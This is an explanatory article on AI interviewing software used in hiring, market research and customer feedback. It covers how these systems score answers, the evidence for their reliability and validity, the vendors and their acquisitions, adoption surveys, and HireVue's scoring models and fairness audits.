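# AI interviewing systems sold to companies: what they do and the evidence for their validity

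## How AI interviewers work and how an interview score is tested

An AI interviewer is software that asks a person questions by voice, video or text chat and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. Employers use it to screen job applicants. Market researchers, who call it an AI moderator, use it to interview consumers, and other firms use it to collect customer feedback. Most current products run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can generate and judge language. Employers usually use the software early in the hiring process. The Vindicator's *Your next job interview could be with an AI bot* (2026) describes recruiters who began screening applicants with chatbots, by phone or text message, because they were swamped with AI-generated applications.

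Whether such software interviews people well is one question. Whether a rating of their answers means anything is another, and it needs different evidence.

### One applicant's interview

The employer sets up the interview before any applicant sees it. Hirevue, a large American seller of hiring software, describes the usual process on its *AI Interviewer* product page. The software drafts questions and a scoring guide from the job description, and the employer edits and approves both.

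At Employment Hero, which sells software for managing staff, the applicant first receives an email that names the role, the company and the deadline after which the link expires. The link opens a page that checks the camera and microphone, followed by a waiting room that shows the applicant's own video beside a panel for the AI interviewer. Recording begins when the applicant presses the start button. The software greets the applicant, explains the process and asks whether to begin, and the applicant answers aloud. It asks questions one at a time, both aloud and in a running transcript, with no countdown. It may ask for more detail, and the applicant may ask it to repeat a question or move on. At the end, the applicant can ask simple questions about hours or type of employment. The applicant then ends the call, and the recording goes to the employer.

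*Taking an AI interview*, a similar guide from TestGorilla, which sells skills tests, allows 10 to 20 minutes for the interview and about two minutes for each question.

The output an employer receives depends on the product. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes the report that the recruitment platform micro1 produces after an interview of 30 to 40 minutes. The report rates each skill on a four-step scale (Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level, Senior) and includes a total score from 0 to 100, a score from automated proctoring, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters seldom open the link, so they know most applicants' interviews only through the report.

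### From speech to report

A voice interviewer usually has three components. Speech recognition turns the applicant's speech into text, an LLM writes what to say next, and speech synthesis says it aloud. A text-chat interviewer needs only the LLM.

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words that the software gets wrong, adds or drops, divided by the number spoken. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, put the rate at around 5 percent for the best English systems, but at about 10.9 percent on average for live transcription. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a two-minute answer has 300 words, so these rates mean about 15 and 33 errors. Heavy accents and the speech of some deaf people can raise the rate. A seller can transcribe the recording again afterwards to improve the scoring, but the AI's replies during the interview still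 depend on the live transcript. The transcript also omits tone of voice, so the LLM can't use it to tell a hesitant yes from a firm one.

The LLM usually works from an interview guide, and some products hold it to the guide more strictly than others. *Can AI interview?* (2026), a comparison of AI-led and human-led chat interviews, describes a strict design in which researchers write all the main questions beforehand. One component decides whether the answer to a screening question opens the next section, and whether the person has already covered a main question, so that the software can skip it. Another rewords questions to fit what the person has said. A third writes follow-up questions, which are the reason for using an LLM, since an ordinary questionnaire cannot probe an answer. Looser designs give the model broad themes and let it invent the questions. The software at micro1 opens with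 a set question for each skill and then generates follow-ups on the spot.

Interviews differ more from one applicant to the next when the guide is looser. That matters in hiring because structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the employer rates every applicant by the same rules, have the best record among interviews conducted by people. Follow-up questions that vary by applicant make an interview less structured, and it is an open question how much structure can be lost before the evidence from human interviewers no longer applies.

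Speech synthesis is probably the least important component for accuracy. Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems*, compared five combinations of components in more than 5,000 interviews by micro1's system, with another LLM marking the transcripts out of ten. They concluded that speech recognition mattered most, since a transcription error affects every later step. Their reasoning is sound, but their figures hardly support the conclusion. Only two of the five combinations differ in the recogniser alone, with one using Google's and the other OpenAI's Whisper. They scored 8.32 and 8.35 for conversational quality, and applicants rated both 4.29 out of five. Google's recogniser looked better overall because the stronger language model, GPT-4.1, ran only alongside it. The five combinations also ran at different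 times, so changes in the applicant pool could account for some of the differences.

After the interview, scoring starts from the transcript. The scoring guide, or rubric, is a grid with a row for each quality the employer cares about and a column for each level. Each cell briefly describes what a person at that level does. Psychologists call these descriptions anchors. In a research system by Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), described in *Beyond the Resumé*, the lowest anchor for autonomy describes someone who relies on other people when problems come up. Their system uses separate models for scoring and interviewing. A "judge" model reads the résumé and assigns a probability to each level of each quality, for instance 20 percent low, 50 percent medium and 30 percent high for programming. After every answer, it revises these probabilities and writes an explanation. The interviewer model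 tries to ask questions that will make the judge more certain. Most vendors of commercial products do not publish how they do the scoring. Aka and colleagues, two of whom have posts at micro1, describe the inputs and outputs of its scorer, but note that the prompts and the method of combining scores are proprietary.

### Asking, scoring and summarising

An AI interviewing product may do one or more of three jobs: ask the questions, score the answers, or summarise them for a person who will judge the applicant. Products come in three formats. In a one-way, or asynchronous, interview, the applicant records answers to set questions and nobody responds; Hirevue offers this as video, audio or written text. In a live interview, a voice or video agent converses with the applicant. In a chat interview, the conversation is typed. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, 2026), an article for the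 personnel managers' association SHRM, uses "AI interviewer" for systems that converse by chat, voice or video. By this definition, a one-way interview has no AI interviewer, even if software scores the recording afterwards. AI scoring is the rating of interview answers by a statistical or language model, whoever or whatever asked the questions.

Sellers often offer several of these systems under one brand, built on different models. Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide* lists the models behind each of its tools. Hirevue scores recorded interviews with models that it built on RoBERTa, an open-source language model from Meta, and trained further on interview transcripts. Its live AI Interviewer, launched in June 2026 (Hirevue, 2026), uses OpenAI's models to generate questions, converse and summarise. A separate tool for summarising interviews runs on Anthropic's Claude. An audit of the RoBERTa scorer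 is therefore not evidence about the live interviewer.

Even if the technology were the same, the evidence would not carry over. Good follow-up questions can draw out a full and relevant answer that the model then scores wrongly. A scorer that agrees with human raters on uninterrupted recordings may do worse on an answer spread across three follow-ups. A fluent summary can leave out the sentence that should have decided the outcome. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) argue more generally that each wider claim about a system needs new evidence, and that an AI agent's success at a recruiting task does not establish that employers can validly select people with it.

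Stuart and colleagues tested their own system in 180 simulated interviews, with an LLM playing applicants who each had one of six hidden skill profiles. After twelve questions, the judge identified the right profile 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent from the résumé alone, which is no better than guessing. So the questions drew out information that the judge could use. But the same model, GPT-5, played interviewer, judge and applicant, and the test included no real people, who might be nervous or have a motive to exaggerate. The researchers call the simulation a coarse indicator.

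### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when the same person or the same answers are assessed again. If an applicant gets 82 on Monday and 61 on Thursday without learning anything in between, the score is unreliable. If the scorer gives the same recording 82 the first time and 61 the second, the difference comes from the scorer alone.

Stuart and colleagues found a clear case of this second kind of fault. They extended an interview with an exchange that should not have changed the ratings, such as one that repeated earlier material, and checked whether any probability moved by more than four percentage points. A judge that rated the interview from scratch each time passed none of the 60 repetition tests. A judge that could see its previous ratings passed 87 percent, and its ratings still changed about as readily as the first judge's when new evidence came in.

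In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.49 cannot correlate above 0.70. High reliability does not make a score valid. Shoe size, for example, can be measured consistently but is no use for predicting performance in most jobs.

Validity is how well the evidence supports using a score for a given purpose. One kind of evidence, convergent validity, is agreement between the score and other measures of the same quality. To test it, Aka and colleagues had an independent expert review 60 recorded micro1 interviews and decide, for each skill, whether the applicant had shown any proficiency. The expert and the AI agreed 96.1 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the AI can separate "Not Familiar" from the higher ratings, but not that it can tell a Junior from a Senior, because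 the expert made only a yes-or-no decision.

Sellers do not all use "reliability" to mean the same thing. Hirevue's *The science behind AI scored* reports an average "reliability" of 0.77 for its models, meaning their correlation with trained human raters. Psychologists also speak of reliability between raters, so the usage is defensible, but the figure does not show whether the same applicant would get the same score if interviewed again a week later.

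A score should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it is distinct from measures of different qualities. If a product rates communication and problem-solving separately, but the two ratings correlate at 0.95 across a thousand applicants, the employer is paying for two scores that measure nearly the same thing, perhaps how well the applicant talks. In a 2022 study summarised by SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, Hickman and colleagues trained models to rate personality from mock video interviews. Most of the models that learned from interviewers' ratings relied on verbal behaviour, including the length of the answers. If length affects several trait scores, those scores will tend to rise and fall together even if the traits themselves are unrelated.

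Criterion validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that the employer cares about, such as job performance. It is usually called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. An employer could test it by scoring 200 applicants, hiring 80 of them without looking at the scores, and comparing the scores a year later with supervisors' ratings of those 80. Few employers do this. In Hickman and colleagues' study, the AI's ratings of conscientiousness correlated with school grades and admissions test results, which are real outcomes, but no participant held a job that the interview was for. Aka and colleagues tracked who passed a later interview with a human manager, and state that they did not observe performance at work.

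### The human benchmark

The benchmark for AI interviewers is how well human interviewers' ratings correlate with job performance. For two decades, the standard figure for structured interviews was .51, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; in the 2022 volume of the *Journal of Applied Psychology*), a meta-analysis, lowered it to .42. Structured interviews still ranked highest in its table, ahead of job knowledge tests at .40 and cognitive ability tests at .31, while unstructured interviews were at .19.

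The .42 is a corrected figure. Nobody observed it directly, and two adjustments stand between it and the raw data.

One adjustment allows for noise in measures of job performance, which are mostly supervisors' ratings. This noise lowers the correlation, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If reliability is .60, as Sackett and colleagues assume, an observed correlation of .36 becomes .36 / √.60, or about .46.

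The other correction allows for range restriction. A validation study can follow only the people who got the job, and if the employer hired on interview scores, those people all scored well. Their scores vary less than those of the whole applicant pool, which lowers the correlation. If an employer hires the top half on the interview alone, the spread of scores among those hired is .60 of the spread among all applicants, so the correction ratio is 1 / .60, or 1.67.

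The older figure went wrong here. It comes from a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues, which had correction ratios from only 14 of 245 studies and applied their average, 1.47, to all of them. But roughly four in five validation studies test current employees, whom the employer hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues show that the spread of interview scores among these employees stays at .90 or more of the spread among all applicants, unless the old method correlated above .50 with the new interview or the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten. So they dropped the correction wherever they could find no sound basis for it, and kept it for studies that followed applicants into the job. They then combined McDaniel's data with a 2014 meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues, weighting by sample size.

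| Structured interviews | Observed correlation | Corrected for noisy job ratings | With the older range correction | Sackett and colleagues' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues (1994) | .28 | .37 | .51 | .37 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues (2014) | .36 | .46 | .70 | .45 |
| Combined | | | | .42 |

(The .70 starts from a slightly larger correction for noisy ratings, which gave .49 in place of .46.)

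Critics have argued that range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accept this but think it implausible that the average study meets the conditions for it. In their earlier paper, they also tried more generous assumptions, which gave a figure of at most .48.

The spread around the average is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use .42 as a pass mark. The middle 80 percent of estimated validities for structured interviews runs from .18 to .66, so a carelessly built interview with human raters can predict very little. An AI seller's raw correlation with job performance should be compared with the observed .28 and .36, because comparing it with .42 would make the AI look worse than it is. The benchmark also comes from interviews that people conducted and rated.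 Sackett and colleagues report that readers asked them how automated video interviews compare, and say they were still waiting for enough validity evidence to answer.

### The impact ratio

Even when a score predicts job performance, one group can still pass far more often than another. The common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 200 men and 160 women take an AI-scored interview, and 60 men and 36 women pass. The men's rate is 30 percent and the women's is 22.5 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 / 30, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so this interview shows that sign.

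The ratio of 0.75 falls slightly short, and three more women passing would raise it to 0.81. With groups of this size, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the interview treated men and women alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but the ratio would still be 0.75. Testers therefore use a test of statistical significance alongside the ratio, as Hirevue says it does before it releases a scoring model. Laws on hiring software also draw on the ratio.

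A good ratio also doesn't show that an interview is good, because a coin toss would pass men and women at nearly the same rate without predicting job performance.

### When nobody gets a score

In market research and surveys, researchers want to know what people think or do, so "valid" means that the answers are truthful, complete, and from the right people. There is usually no score to validate.

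How truthfully people answer depends partly on the interview format. Tirumala and colleagues review studies in which people were more forthcoming with an automated system than with a human interviewer, particularly on sensitive subjects. Other work in their review found that people are more likely to round numbers when speaking than when typing, and suggested that people who hear a long list of options may favour the first or the last.

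Completeness depends mostly on the follow-ups, and researchers can partly check it by machine. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) tested whether LLMs can rate the qualities of an interview answer as people do, using 2,400 human judgments on 100 interview excerpts. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 against the typical human rating and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.68. Rewording the instructions to GPT-5.4 lowered its average slightly, to 0.71 and 0.67. Such a model can flag an answer that lacks detail, but it can't verify that a detailed answer is true.

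Good questioning cannot make up for recruiting the wrong people. If a company pays for interviews with cat owners about cat food and a third of the participants have no cat, the transcripts may be worthless, even if they are long and lively. Some companies that sell AI interviewers also recruit the participants. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which compared five AI interviewers in 15 studies with 450 people, found its participants through one such company, Listen Labs. Buyers of such a service have to check the seller's recruiting as well as its software.

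## Who sells AI interviewers and who buys them

Companies buy AI interviewers for hiring, market and user research, and customer feedback. Most sellers specialise in one of these uses, but in the autumn of 2026 two large business-software companies, Dayforce and Salesforce, each agreed to buy a specialist seller.

### Hiring

Hirevue sold one-way interviews for years before it added a live AI interviewer in 2026. Ribbon's main product is a live voice interviewer, and micro1 runs one inside its recruitment platform. Other sellers have added an AI interviewer to broader software. They include Eightfold, known for matching applicants to jobs, and Greenhouse, whose main product tracks applications. Recruitment outsourcers, which hire staff for other companies, use AI interviewers for jobs that attract many applicants, such as call-centre work.

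Ribbon is a typical case. Dayforce (2026), which sells payroll and personnel software, described the product when it announced its purchase of Ribbon. The employer supplies a job description, and the software writes the questions and a scoring rubric, using relevant past interviews. The applicant can have a two-way conversation with a voice interviewer at any hour. During the interview, the software can check for unusual sounds, eye movements and response times, which might mean that someone is reading out answers. The software then evaluates the transcript for the employer.

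About 90 percent of Ribbon's customers use the default settings it recommends, so a fault in those settings would affect hundreds of companies. The rubric is drawn from past interviews, and if those were poor at picking good workers, the rubric probably will be too.

Dayforce signed the agreement on October 23, 2026, and did not disclose the price. It said Ribbon had completed more than a million interviews. Dayforce plans to build the interviewer into its own recruiting software once the deal closes.

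### Market and user research

Research buyers use AI interviewers to gather findings, not to make decisions about the people interviewed. Listen Labs, a San Francisco company, launched its product in April 2025. The buyer supplies only a research question, and the software designs the study, recruits participants from a network of more than 50 million people, and interviews them in more than 120 languages, according to Salesforce (2026). Interviews take place by audio or video. According to Research Live's *Listen Labs raises $69m*, the buyer receives reports, lists of themes, slides and highlight reels.

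Outset, Strella, Conveo and Glaut sell similar products. Forrester's *AI-Moderated Interviews Expand How Teams Conduct Customer Research*, by an analyst who spoke with vendors and researchers, recommends AI interviewers for quick, directional findings from conversations of under 30 minutes, but not to replace in-depth research. Forrester also advises buyers to screen participants for willingness to talk to an AI. This should reduce dropouts, but it also excludes people who dislike such software, which could distort research on a product that uses AI.

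Some companies in this market use AI to simulate how customers would respond instead of interviewing them. A profile of Listen Labs on the job site Simplify names two such rivals, Simile and Aaru. Listen Labs also sells simulations, which it calls digital twins and bases on real customers' behaviour. Evidence that its interviews work well would not show that its simulations do.

Listen Labs, which sells AI interviewers, raised $69 million in January 2026 in a round led by Ribbit Capital, after raising $27 million in 2025. About seven months later, it was in talks for another $125 million at a valuation of around $1.5 billion, triple its earlier valuation, according to The Information's *A Customer Feedback Startup Is in Talks For $125 Million Financing*. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, bought the company instead, signing the agreement on September 29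 and completing the purchase on November 2.

Salesforce's announcement gives no price. Press reports of the talks gave a figure of $2 billion, which Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*, put at 67 times revenue. That implies revenue of about $30 million a year. Metinko (2026) suggests in *Listen Labs buy could be just the start in consumer research* that older research firms such as Nielsen and Kantar could soon take an interest in the field too.

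### Customer feedback

Qualtrics and Medallia are the established customer feedback companies, known for the short surveys people receive after a purchase or a support call. Newer voice tools replace the survey's comment box with a conversation. The Information describes voice AI as a growing way for businesses to gather spoken feedback and lists Listen Labs as a provider.

Simplify lists studies of why customers leave among Listen Labs' services. These differ from market research mainly in that the buyer supplies the people to interview. The buyer has to know which customers have left, because a general panel would contain few of them. The AI interviewer asks these former customers about the company, and the buyer receives their reasons for leaving. Salesforce intends Listen Labs to complement its marketing and customer-service software, which would bring the interviews closer to the records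 of who bought, complained or left.

### Why employers want them

Employers face far more applications than their staff can read. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* found that 71 percent of candidates use AI to write résumés and 64 percent use it for cover letters. Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard* reproduces a Greenhouse benchmark based on more than 17 million applications to over 800 European organisations. Between 2022 and 2025, applications rose by 385 percent, recruiting teams shrank by 57 percent, and monthly hires per recruiter rose by 113 percent. If these averages describe the same organisations, total hiring fell by about 8 percent (2.13 × 0.43 = 0.92), and each hire took about five times as many applications as before.

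Résumés also reveal less than they used to. Applicants can now tailor them to a job advert in seconds, so a good match is weak evidence of skill or interest. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports a Greenhouse survey of employers in the UK and Ireland. In the survey, 55 percent of employers had seen applicants claim skills they lacked, and 25 percent had seen résumés with hidden text aimed at AI screeners. Employers also believed they were rejecting real candidates, with 89 percent saying they had turned some away because their applications looked fake or AI-generated.

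Many employers responded by adding another interview with a person, but few applicants get that far. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says five in 100 applications reach an interview in the UK and Ireland. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) quotes his wider figure of three in 100.

Greenhouse's head of voice AI, Ophir Samson, argues from these numbers that most applicants never had a chance of speaking to a person, so their alternative to an AI interview is no interview. That is a fair point about the 95 or 97 applicants who would otherwise hear nothing, but it doesn't apply to the few who would have spoken to a recruiter and now speak to software first.

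AI interviewers make interviews cheap for employers, but applicants can automate their answers too, so interviews may become less informative, as résumés have. Fortune (2025) cites an earlier Greenhouse finding that 65 percent of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, including by reading from AI-generated scripts and appearing as deepfakes. This is presumably why Ribbon checks eye movements and response times.

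### How many employers use them

Companies that sell hiring software paid for two widely reported employer surveys from the autumn of 2026. BambooHR's *Workers Lose 20 Days of Productivity to Troubleshooting AI Each Year* (2026), published in September, reports a survey of US office workers that included 520 HR professionals. Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia for its November report.

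TestGorilla surveyed 1,084 organisations in 2025, according to Mearian (2025) in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*. SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, though the report's methods note gives 1,722.

| Survey | Who paid | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mearian, 2025 | TestGorilla, which sells skills tests | US organisations that use generative AI for at least initial interviews | 21% |
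| SHRM, December 2025 | SHRM | HR professionals who report any use of AI in recruiting | 27% |
| BambooHR, September 2026 | BambooHR, which sells personnel software | HR professionals who would trust AI to conduct a candidate interview on its own | 67% |
| Human Resources Director, November 2026 | Greenhouse, which sells an AI interviewer | Employers that already use structured AI interviews | 52% |
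| The same, with planners | Greenhouse | Employers that use them or plan to within a year | 73% |

BambooHR's 67 percent measures trust in AI to conduct interviews, and respondents could answer yes without working for a company that uses an AI interviewer. The headline of Tilo's 2026 trade-press report on the survey, *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds*, could easily lead a reader to think otherwise. Only 34 percent of the other employees said they would trust AI to conduct interviews. Trust is also lower for hiring decisions than for interviews. In a survey by Avature, which sells recruitment software, only 8 percent trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight.

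Greenhouse's 52 percent does measure use, but it is much higher than SHRM's 27 percent, even though SHRM counted AI of every kind in recruiting. SHRM's staff list the most common uses as writing job adverts, screening résumés and scheduling interviews, so AI interviews alone must have been rarer than 27 percent in that sample. Use has probably grown since, but the people surveyed also differ. Recruiters work disproportionately at large employers that hire a lot, and SHRM found AI in the HR departments of 60 percent of organisations with at least 5,000 staff, against 33 percent of those with fewer than 100. The press coverage of Greenhouse's survey also doesn't define a "structured AI interview" or print the question, so someone whose company sends out one-way interviews and scores them with AI might well have said yes.

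Use also varies by country. Among the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, 41 percent already used AI interviews. Unless Greenhouse weighted the answers, the figure for the other three countries combined works out to about 58 percent. AI interviews seem to be common among employers that recruit heavily, but there seems to be no good estimate for employers as a whole.

Applicants report a higher figure. In Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring*, a survey of 2,950 job seekers in the same five countries, 63 percent of US respondents said they had had an AI interview. The share could be this high even if few applications lead to one, because each person can send many applications. If one application in 50 led to an AI interview, 64 percent of people who sent 50 applications would have at least one.

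Most applicants seem willing to take part, though many want conditions. Kitson reports that only 8 percent of job seekers in the UK and Ireland would refuse outright. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that in the five-country survey, 46 percent wanted the option of a human interviewer and 44 percent wanted employers to tell them about the AI beforehand. It also reports that 38 percent came away with a better view of the employer and 34 percent with a worse one.

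### What sellers claim, and what would prove it

Sellers mainly promise speed. Dayforce expects Ribbon to help employers screen people faster, and Salesforce describes customer research that takes days instead of months. An employer can test the hiring claim by measuring the time from application to job offer with and without the software. Shortlisted candidates in the UK and Ireland wait an average of 19 days for a first interview, so an AI interviewer available the same day could save nearly three weeks. It would save less if the applicants it passes then have to wait to see a manager.

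Claimed savings depend on the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software gives each a 15-minute interview. That saves 250 hours if human interviewers would otherwise have done the same. At Chait's rate of three in 100, though, the employer would have interviewed only 30 people, which takes 15 hours at half an hour each. Greenhouse itself urges that a recruiter review the AI's scores before anyone advances or is rejected, which would take 83 hours at five minutes per applicant. The employer might still gain by finding better people, but its recruiters would be busier than before. A fair test would count all staff time and fees per hire, including time spent on unsuitable people whom the software let through.

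The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) describes a blind review of transcripts in which AI-led interviews had better questions than human-led ones and varied less in quality. This is the right kind of evidence for consistent questioning, but the review did not test the reliability of the scores.

Ribbon's chief executive, Arsham Ghahramani, says that the merged companies can make hiring "more fair". To support this claim, a seller would need pass rates by sex, race, age and disability for both the AI and the process it replaced, on comparable applicants. An impact ratio for the AI alone can't show an improvement, because the recruiters' ratio is unknown. An AI interviewer could be fairer than the recruiters and still fall below the four-fifths line. In BambooHR's survey, 33 percent of HR professionals had noticed a pattern of demographic bias in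 AI tools they use for hiring. The survey recorded impressions of hiring tools of all kinds, so it doesn't refute Ghahramani's claim and is only weak evidence about AI interviewers.

The claim that matters most to employers, that they will hire better people, is also the hardest to prove. Hirevue says hiring is "becoming predictive". In Greenhouse's survey, 40 percent of employers that used AI interviews said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. But they were judging people who had just done well in the AI interview, and they could not know whom the old process would have found. A convincing test would assign applicants at random to the AI interview or the usual process, then compare the job performance of those hired from each group a year later. Few buyers are likely to run one, since 56 percent of the HR professionals in SHRM's survey said they do not formally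 measure the success of their AI investments.

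## HireVue's scoring of recorded video interviews

HireVue, which now spells its name Hirevue, sells one-way interviews that software can score. The evidence therefore covers AI scoring, not how well software asks questions. There is an unusual amount of evidence, and the company's own staff wrote much of it.

### From faces to words

In 2019 HireVue's software analysed applicants' facial movements, word choice and voice through their own cameras, then ranked them by an "employability" score, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*. More than 100 employers used the software, including Hilton, Unilever and Goldman Sachs, and it had analysed more than a million job seekers.

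On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, filed a complaint against HireVue, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC alleged that HireVue deceptively claimed not to use facial recognition, arguing that the Commission's definition of the term includes software that reads expressions or emotions from the geometry of a face, even if it identifies nobody. It also alleged that HireVue unfairly judged applicants with secret and unproven algorithms, and that applicants could neither see their scores nor effectively challenge them. According to EPIC, HireVue itself said that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 percent of a score.

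According to Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change on January 12, 2021. Its chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), explained in *Industry leadership* that software had become so much better at analysing language that visual data no longer added much predictive power. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, then the chief executive, told Kahn that this wasn't worth the concern about bias. EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry.

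Applicants' faces accounted for 10 to 30 percent of the score, while nonverbal data improved the prediction by 0.25 percent. If both figures describe similar models, applicants' faces could change their scores considerably while making those scores hardly any more accurate. The facial data may have mostly duplicated what the words already conveyed. If not, some applicants ranked lower because of their expressions, with almost no benefit to employers.

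Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still analyzing intonation after it dropped facial analysis. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) states that the scoring now relies only on what the applicant says, and not on facial expressions, body language, surroundings or tone of voice.

A text-only scorer still depends on the transcript. With its 2021 announcement, HireVue released an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. The auditors had examined one assessment for early-career applicants and found that it worked as advertised on fairness. But they suggested that HireVue look into how the system treats different accents, Kahn reports. They also found that minority applicants more often gave very short answers, which the software had trouble scoring and passed to human reviewers. A deaf employee's later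 complaint against Intuit and HireVue also concerns transcription.

### How the scoring model learns

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 2024) is the fullest account of how HireVue builds its models. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth, Christopher Hartwell, is at Utah State University. They built one model for each of 15 "competencies", such as Adaptability, Composure and Problem Solving.

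HireVue hired 30 evaluators with little experience of rating interviews to rate recorded answers from real applicants. It trained them for about two hours, plus a session of 60 to 90 minutes on each competency. They rated each answer from 1 (Novice) to 5 (Expert) against written anchors. For Adaptability, a novice reacts badly to a change and needs a manager to make the adjustments, while an expert treats it as a challenge and helps other people adapt. At least two evaluators, and usually three, rated every answer separately, and HireVue trained the model to reproduce their average rating.

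Software then transcribes the answer and turns the transcript into two sets of numbers. The first covers a long list of words, with a 1 for each word that appears in the answer and a 0 for each that doesn't. The second is a set of 768 numbers from the language model RoBERTa that represent the meaning of words in context, so "green" gets different numbers in "green car" and "green initiative".

The model itself is a weighted sum. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training consists of finding the weights that make this total as small as possible:

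(squared gaps between the model's scores and the evaluators' ratings) + λ × (sum of squared weights) + β × (score gaps between demographic groups)

The λ term discourages large weights. Without it, the Adaptability model could fit its training answers almost perfectly and fail on new ones, because it had 9,175 numbers describing each answer and only 2,829 answers to learn from. The β term penalises differences in scores by sex, race and age. Raising β narrows those differences but makes the scores agree less closely with the evaluators. Two psychologists chose the setting for each model.

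*HireVue's Assessment Science*, a company white paper (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), reports the trade-off for one model. The correlation with the evaluators' ratings fell from .58 to .55, and the impact ratio for women rose from 0.76 to 0.93. The pass rates printed for the original model, 53 and 80 percent, give a ratio of 0.66 instead of 0.76, which would make the improvement larger. The loss of agreement with the evaluators is small relative to the improvement, if their ratings are the right target.

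The current version works in much the same way. HireVue now has 19 competency models. Across 99,411 answers, their scores correlate at .69 on average with expert evaluators' ratings. Applicants can opt out of AI scoring, and a recruiter then rates their answers on the same scale.

Employers set the thresholds that determine how scores are used. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) gives an example with three tiers, each covering about a third of the scale. The recruiter advances applicants in the top tier, watches the interviews of those in the middle before deciding, and watches those in the bottom tier only if there aren't enough other applicants. The employer makes the decision, as HireVue says, but in a process like this one nobody may ever watch a low-scoring applicant's recording.

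### What the 2024 study found

Liff and colleagues tested the 15 models on eight samples, all from the United States. The first was the rated answers, which numbered from 1,386 for Negotiation and Persuasion to 2,829 for Adaptability. They trained each model on nine-tenths of its answers and scored the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times so that every answer got a score from a version of the model that had not trained on it. The scores correlated with the evaluators' averages at .66, ranging from .55 for Team Orientation to .74 for Compassion.

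The evaluators' averages had a reliability of .66, which means that a second panel's averages would be expected to correlate with the first's at about .66. The model therefore matched the panel's ratings about as well as another panel would have. But Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist whom HireVue (2020) brought in to audit its assessments, found the evaluators' agreement "a bit lower than desirable". He compared it with an average reliability of .84 for structured interviews in an older meta-analysis, but said the two figures might not be on the same scale.

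To estimate test-retest reliability, the researchers compared the scores of applicants who had taken two interviews measuring the same competency, usually because they had applied for another job or reapplied for the same one. This gave 181,745 pairs of scores, a little over six weeks apart on average. The average correlation was .72, ranging from .51 for Safety and Compliance to .82 for Communication.

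If an employer sorts applicants into thirds by their score on a single competency, a correlation of .72 means that about a third of those in the bottom tier would land in a higher tier the next time, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. An overall score averaged across several competencies should be steadier. HireVue's 2025 statement calls its models "completely consistent", which is fair if it means that every answer goes through the same calculation, but an applicant's answers vary from one interview to the next.

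Score differences between demographic groups were small. Liff and colleagues measured them with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. In the first sample, the gaps ranged from 0.14 in favour of the reference group (white, male or under 40) to 0.06 against it. Employers had not supplied applicants' demographics for this sample, so software guessed each person's sex, race and age group from a still image of the video. In an earlier test, the software guessed race correctly 87 percent of the time. Wrong guesses mix the groups and so tend to make the measured gaps too small.

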